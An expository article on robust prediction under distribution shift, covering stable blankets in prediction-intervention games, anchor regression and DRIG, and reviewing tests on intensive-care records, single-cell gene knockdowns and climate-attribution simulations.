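All noise terms have variance 1, and the follower controls X₃. The best predictor based on X₁ alone has an error of 1. Using the stable blanket, X₁ and X₂, lowers the error to 1/2. Using all three covariates gives an error of 1/3 if the follower does nothing and 1/3 + t²/9 if the follower adds t to X₃, so the stable blanket has the lower error once |t| exceeds about 1.22.

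The paper proves that in every environment the stable blanket gives the lowest error among all predictors that ignore the manipulated effects of Y and everything downstream of them. The stable blanket is also never worse than the direct causes if the follower wants to maximise the leader's error, or if the follower wants a high or a low prediction and has a cost that does not depend on f. For other objectives, the direct causes can be better.

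A predictor that uses the manipulated covariates may still have a smaller worst-case error. The stable blanket is optimal among all predictors if the follower can always make these covariates useless without changing the distribution of the blanket. In the linear system, he could do this by replacing X₃ with pure noise. If the follower can only add a shift with t² ≤ 5, the best linear predictor gives X₃ a small weight and has a worst-case error of 0.46 rather than 1/2. Knowing the bound helps little here because X₂ already provides most of the information.

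Using only the stable blanket can give a much larger error than using all the covariates. In one of the paper's examples, Y is a fair coin and the follower controls X₂, which can depend on Y. X₁ equals Y if X₂ = 0, and differs from Y with probability p if X₂ = 1. The stable blanket is empty because X₁ is downstream of X₂, a manipulated effect of Y. The stable blanket predictor is therefore always 1/2, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses both X₁ and X₂ has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1, because nothing the follower does to X₂ can make X₁ uninformative.

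The intervention set also explains why the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues on invariant subsets seems to favour the direct causes. The theorem allows all interventions that preserve the mechanism of Y and keep Y's causes within their training range, and some of these make even X₂, the safe effect in the linear system, useless for predicting Y. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* extends the theorem from squared error to other losses.

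If the leader does not know the graph, she can look for sets of covariates that pass an invariance test across several training environments, and use the most predictive set or average over the best ones. With d covariates there are 2^d sets to test, unless she first discards the weak covariates. A set that was invariant in training may also no longer be invariant under a new intervention.

A drawn graph can also be wrong. The paper tested the methods in a light tunnel, a physical device with a lamp and several sensors. The outcome was a yes-or-no variable derived from one infrared sensor. To lower the average prediction, the follower could interfere with two other sensors, choosing among up to 49 settings. According to a graph based on partial information about the device, only the lamp's colour settings were safe to use. The data contradicted this graph, probably because background light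 affected all the sensors. The averaging method, trained on three environments, also used two more sensors that the follower could not touch. It tied with a predictor built on the corrected graph for the lowest error, except under the tightest limits on the follower. The follower could strongly influence only the predictor that used all covariates.

### What the analyst has to supply

The methods ask for different knowledge in advance. Anchor regression and DRIG are included for comparison.

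| Method | Causal graph | Mechanisms that may change | Size of the change | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression and DRIG | No | Learned from the training shifts | Yes, through γ | Anchors or several environments; linearity |
| Parametric robustness sets | Only to read the change causally | Yes, with the form of the change | Yes, through λ | The changing variables are observed |
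| Synthetic environments | No | None for finite λ; only the mix of covariates changes | As a price, through λ | For the causal function, independent noise and an untestable condition |
| Partial transportability | Yes, including hidden confounders | Yes | No | Discrete variables; a search that finds the maximum |
| Prediction-intervention games | Yes, or several environments | Yes, the covariates within the follower's reach | No, but optimality requires strong interventions | The equation for Y stays the same |

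An error in the causal graph can do more harm than an error in the assumed size of the shift. An analyst who sets γ somewhat too low in anchor regression loses some accuracy under a larger shift, as in the gene system. But if she fails to mark a mechanism in the graph as one that can change, a classifier with a small computed bound can be wrong almost every time. She can detect the omission from the training data only if that mechanism already differed between the training environments.

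## Tests on medical, genetic and climate data

The guarantees hold for shifts inside a method's robustness set, but nobody can confirm in advance that the shift at the next hospital or in the next experiment will fall inside it. Tests on real data show how often the penalties help anyway. The bike-rental and taxi tests in earlier sections each covered a single city, but researchers have also tested the methods on intensive-care records, gene knockdowns and climate simulations.

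### Nine intensive-care databases

Londschien and colleagues used the records of about 400,000 patients in what was, to their knowledge, the largest application of anchor regression to date. They judged six databases from the United States and Europe similar enough to train on. When testing on one of these six, they trained on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing: one from 12 hospitals around Chicago, with sparser records, one from a children's hospital in China, and one of patients with suspected infections in the Chinese city of Zigong.

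The models predicted two blood values, lactate four hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead, both on a log scale. High lactate is a sign of failing circulation, and high creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys. The models also predicted whether circulatory failure would begin within eight hours and whether acute kidney injury would begin within 48 hours. Each model had 100 to 200 covariates summarising the patient's recent vital signs, laboratory values and treatments. The anchor was the database label, and the baseline was the same model with γ = 1, which is ordinary training on the pooled data.

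The table shows the approximate reductions in mean squared error that they report for creatinine. A dash means that they report no notable gain.

| Database | Patients | Mean log creatinine | Gain, boosted trees | Gain, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 207 hospitals | 97,458 | 0.23 | 1% | minor |
| Boston, 2001–2008 | 16,277 | 0.23 | 1% | minor |
| Boston, 2008–2022 | 43,399 | 0.27 | – | – |
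| Amsterdam | 8,946 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Switzerland | 11,719 | 0.12 | 1% | – |
| Salzburg | 12,085 | 0.12 | – | 1–3% |
| Chicago (test only) | 14,426 | 0.25 | 1% | – |
| Zigong (test only) | 1,826 | 0.05 | – | 1–3% |
| Children's hospital (test only) | 5,053 | −0.38 | 3% | 1–3% |

Each kind of model gained in five of the nine databases, but both kinds gained in only three. For kidney injury, boosted trees gained about 4% at the children's hospital and 1% at some others. These gains are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks rare events.

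These gains come from curves that show the error on the new database at every γ. A hospital without recorded outcomes could not draw such a curve and would have to choose γ by cross-validation across the training databases, which usually selects a small value.

In the linear model, the robustness set contains only shifts that move the mean outcome by at most √γ times its typical deviation between training databases. For the six training databases, the typical deviation from their overall mean log creatinine is about 0.04, weighted by number of measurements. The children's hospital lies 0.61 below that mean, about 15 times as far, so the guarantee can't cover it unless γ exceeds roughly 200. Covering Zigong requires a γ of about 20.

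The penalty also helped in cases where its assumptions clearly failed. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the patient's condition influences them and they are not valid anchors. With these codes as anchors, a suitable γ still lowered the error of the linear model for lactate in Salzburg, in Chicago and at the children's hospital. The same was true with anchors based on the ward, insurance type and year of admission, or on the patient's identity. Londschien and colleagues see this as evidence that the method tolerates invalid anchors. It may also mean that the penalty acts partly as ordinary regularisation, which would fit their earlier finding that the best γ is smaller when the model already shrinks its coefficients strongly.

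### What a gain of 1% is worth

The percentages are hard to compare because the databases differ far more in how predictable their patients are than in how much the penalty helps. Londschien and colleagues therefore asked how many local patients a hospital would need before a model trained only on them matched the external model. They drew 20 local samples of each size, starting at 25 patients, and used the median error.

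For creatinine, fewer than 100 local patients were enough at the children's hospital, even at the best γ. Elsewhere the penalty had more effect on the number of patients needed. At the best γ, this number roughly doubled for the older Boston database with boosted trees, and for the US-wide, Salzburg and Zigong databases with the linear model.

A rough calculation shows how a 1% reduction in error can double the number of local observations needed to outperform the external model. Least squares with p covariates and n independent observations has an expected error that exceeds the best possible error by a fraction of about p/n. If the external model's error exceeds the best possible by a fraction d, least squares on local data does better once n exceeds p/d. With 150 covariates and d = 2%, this takes 7,500 observations. If the penalty lowers d to 1%, it takes 15,000. A similar gain has less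 effect on this number when the external model is poor. Lowering d from 50% to 45% reduces the total error by about 3% but raises the number only from 300 to about 330.

Londschien and colleagues also cite a scaling rule from earlier work on these data, under which quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data. By that rule, the penalty's best gains are comparable to those from quadrupling the external data.

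### When local data are the better choice

A hospital with some recorded outcomes can do more than choose between the two models. For the linear model, Londschien and colleagues minimise

(sum of squared errors on local data) + α × (squared distance between b and the external coefficients)

With a single covariate of mean square 1 and n local observations, the solution is an average of the local least-squares slope, with weight n, and the external slope, with weight α. For boosted trees, they keep the external model's splits, recompute the leaf values from local patients, and average the new values with the old. They choose γ and the external model's weight by cross-validation on the local patients.

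The best strategy depends on the number of local patients. A hospital with very few does best using the external model unchanged, one with more does best refitting that model, and one with many does best training only on its own data. For boosted trees on five of the six training databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. At the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine. The upper figures are uncertain because Londschien and colleagues extrapolated beyond the number of patients available in each database.

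Robustness to unknown shifts therefore matters most in a narrow range of cases. A hospital with no recorded outcomes has to rely on it entirely, but one with outcomes for a few thousand patients can use them to correct the external model directly.

### A small intensive-care test of DRIG

Shen and colleagues predicted a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States, treating each region as an environment, and tested on 67 patients from the Boston hospital. The 31 covariates were 17 measurements and 14 indicators of missing values.

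DRIG had a lower test error than pooled least squares over a range of γ. Anchor regression and group DRO did not improve on pooled least squares. DRIG's exact guarantee did not apply to these data.

With 67 patients and normally distributed errors, the standard error of a mean squared error is about 17% of its value. Comparing two methods on the same patients is more precise, but a 1% gain, like the one from anchor boosting for creatinine at the same hospital, would still be hard to detect. The comparison also shows the test error at each γ but includes no rule an analyst could have used to choose γ beforehand.

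### Gene knockdowns

The single-cell tests use a published experiment in which researchers suppressed, or knocked down, genes one at a time in human retinal cells. Shen and colleagues took the ten most active genes and predicted one of them from the other nine. They chose to predict a gene whose variance rose in every knockdown environment. Suppressing this gene hardly raised the variances of the other nine, which suggests that it does not regulate them.

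The training data were 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten environments of roughly 100 to 500 cells, one for each suppressed gene. In each test environment, a gene outside those ten was suppressed. In DRIG's model, such a gene is a hidden variable, and suppressing it changes the noise terms of several observed genes. Shen and colleagues kept 50 of the hundreds of candidate test environments, choosing those where least squares fitted to the undisturbed cells had the largest error.

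DRIG's largest error over these environments fell as γ rose and changed little beyond γ = 5. Anchor regression followed the same pattern, but its errors were generally larger. Group DRO did worse than both.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* repeats this design with the same outcome, covariates and rule for choosing the test environments, and reports numerical results. The table shows the largest test error, averaged over 20 random training sets of about 5,000 cells. The last two columns show results for the penalty on uneven errors within each environment, first alone and then combined with DRIG.

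| Knockdown environments in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Uneven-error penalty | Penalty and DRIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

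With all ten environments, the largest error is 8% lower for anchor regression than for pooled least squares, and 16% lower for DRIG. More varied training data help even without a penalty, since the error of pooled least squares falls by 26% from the first row to the last. But DRIG with three environments does better than pooled least squares with ten, so the penalty can replace several experiments.

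The uneven-error penalty lowers the error by a third when there are no knockdowns to learn from, but adding environments barely lowers it further. DRIG overtakes the penalty at five environments.

All these figures except those for pooled least squares are best cases, because the paper chose each method's settings to minimize the largest test error. With no knockdowns in training, the chosen λ was always 100,000 or 1,000,000, at the top of the range. In a separate comparison on all 13,350 training cells, the combined method reached 0.681. It was tuned over 225 settings (nine pairs of penalty weights, each with 25 stopping times), while DRIG alone was tuned over six. In the last row of the table, the combined method is ahead of DRIG by 0.011, about one standard error, which is too little to show which is better with ten environments.

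The choice of test environments matters as much as the tuning. Keeping the 50 cases that least squares predicted worst is a sensible way to study strong shifts, but it gives little information about a typical knockdown. In further examples from Shen and colleagues, as γ increased, DRIG's error fell steadily for some knockdowns, fell and then rose for others, and rose from the start for a third group. In the earlier test of causal regularisation on these cells, pooled least squares did slightly better in most environments when the training data were complete. On these data, the penalties seem to reduce the largest errors but slightly increase the error in many milder cases.

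It is also unclear whether the knockdowns meet DRIG's assumptions. Suppressing a gene can make its activity less variable, and the variances of the nine covariates did not consistently rise. When variances fall, the undisturbed cells are the least disturbed environment only if changes in the means make up for the drop. The uneven-error penalty assumes that the equation for the outcome stays the same, which may not hold because one training environment suppresses the outcome gene itself.

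Sola and colleagues used the same ten genes and training cells to test CIRRL. They do not state how they selected the test environments, so their errors can't be compared with those in the table. They could not clearly determine the number of hidden features from the data, so they recommend three or four.

Shen and colleagues also tested the two versions of DRIG that use target data. They merged the 50 test environments into one target population and drew small labelled samples from it. With relatively few labels, both versions did better than every method that used only training data. DRIG-A+ also did better than least squares fitted to the labelled sample, but its advantage shrank as the sample grew, much as the value of external data did in the hospitals.

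### Climate attribution

Climate scientists use attribution to determine whether a particular driver, such as greenhouse gases, caused part of an observed change. In *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022) predict the strength of one driver from a map of temperatures. They use other drivers as anchors because these also change temperatures and can distort the prediction. The map of regression coefficients is called a fingerprint. The covariates (temperatures) are effects of the outcome (the driver's strength), so the causal coefficients are zero and a purely causal predictor would be useless, but anchor regression still applies.

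In their first test, they predicted the warming influence of CO₂ in simulations with a stronger or weaker sun. The sun's output varied by up to ±6 watts per square metre in the training data and by up to ±25 in the test data. They compared ridge regression (γ = 1) with anchor regression at γ = 100, using the same ridge penalty for both.

| Fingerprint | Root-mean-square error, normal sun | Root-mean-square error, sun changed by ±25 |
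|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 100 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Under the strong solar changes, the penalty reduces the squared error by 78%. Ridge regression wrongly attributes much of the extra solar warming to CO₂, and the correlation between its errors and the solar forcing is −0.95, compared with −0.42 for anchor regression. But when solar forcing is normal, the penalty increases the root-mean-square error by 27%. If the squared error grows with the square of the solar change, as in the linear theory, the two fingerprints are equally accurate at a change of about 5 watts per square metre.

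The test matches the theorem unusually well because the anchor is known, nothing else in the system influences it, and the test shift is a larger version of the training shift. If the three solar states were equally common in training, γ = 100 covers changes up to 49 watts per square metre, about twice the change in the test. But Székely and colleagues created the training data by scaling down the average temperature pattern of the strong solar simulations. The response to the sun is therefore linear by construction, and the test does not show what happens when a stronger sun produces a different temperature pattern.

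Their standard examples of anchors are solar and volcanic forcing, but in the two larger experiments they protect against other human influences. These experiments use 102 simulation runs of 165 years each from 27 climate models. About half the runs include the historical drivers, and the rest have no external forcing. Each of 50 random splits uses half the climate models for training and the other half for testing.

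In the first experiment, the outcome is greenhouse-gas forcing and the anchor is aerosol forcing, the influence of airborne particles. Anchor regression had about the same total error on the validation data as ridge regression, but it reduced the part of the error related to aerosols from about 0.2 to 0.1 watts per square metre. It also weakened the correlation between the errors and the anchor from about −0.55 to −0.2.

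An attribution test then checks whether the predicted forcing follows the true forcing more closely than it would in runs without forcing. With the anchor fingerprint, the test raised a false alarm in 5.0% of cases, as intended, and detected the greenhouse-gas influence in 99.3%. With the roles reversed, using aerosol forcing as the outcome and CO₂ as the anchor, the rates were 3.8% and 100%. These rates are for the anchor fingerprint, so they do not by themselves show that the penalty improved attribution. The evidence for an improvement is that the errors were less strongly linked to the other driver.

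Székely and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, giving equal weight to the total error and to the part related to the anchor. This rule selected 1,000,000, the largest value they tried, in 47 of the 50 splits of the greenhouse-gas experiment. Half of the criterion directly favours a large penalty, so the chosen value is weak evidence of how much aerosols may change in future.

The two forcings are also strongly negatively correlated in the historical runs. In the linear theory, anchor regression treats this association as an effect of the anchor on the outcome. Its guarantee therefore covers futures in which both forcings move further in their historical proportion, but not one in which countries clean up their air while greenhouse gases keep rising. The experiment did not test such a change, because the held-out climate models followed the same historical drivers.

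### Gains and the match to the theory

The gains are largest where the test shift is closest to the shifts the theorems cover. Squared error falls by up to 78% under a stronger version of a known solar shift, and the largest error falls by 8 to 16% for knockdowns of unseen genes. For new hospitals, the improvement is typically 1 to 3%, and there is none at several hospitals. The error measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the order is plausible. A new hospital differs in its patients, equipment, treatment rules and noise at once, and a penalty on mean errors addresses only part of this.

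The intensive-care and single-cell studies mostly report errors either at the γ that worked best on the test data or over a whole range of γ. The exact γ matters less where the error curve is flat. In the single-cell data, any γ above about 5 gave nearly the same largest error, so an analyst who expected strong shifts could have chosen a value in that range without seeing the test cells. For knockdowns with mild effects, the same choice would have increased the error.
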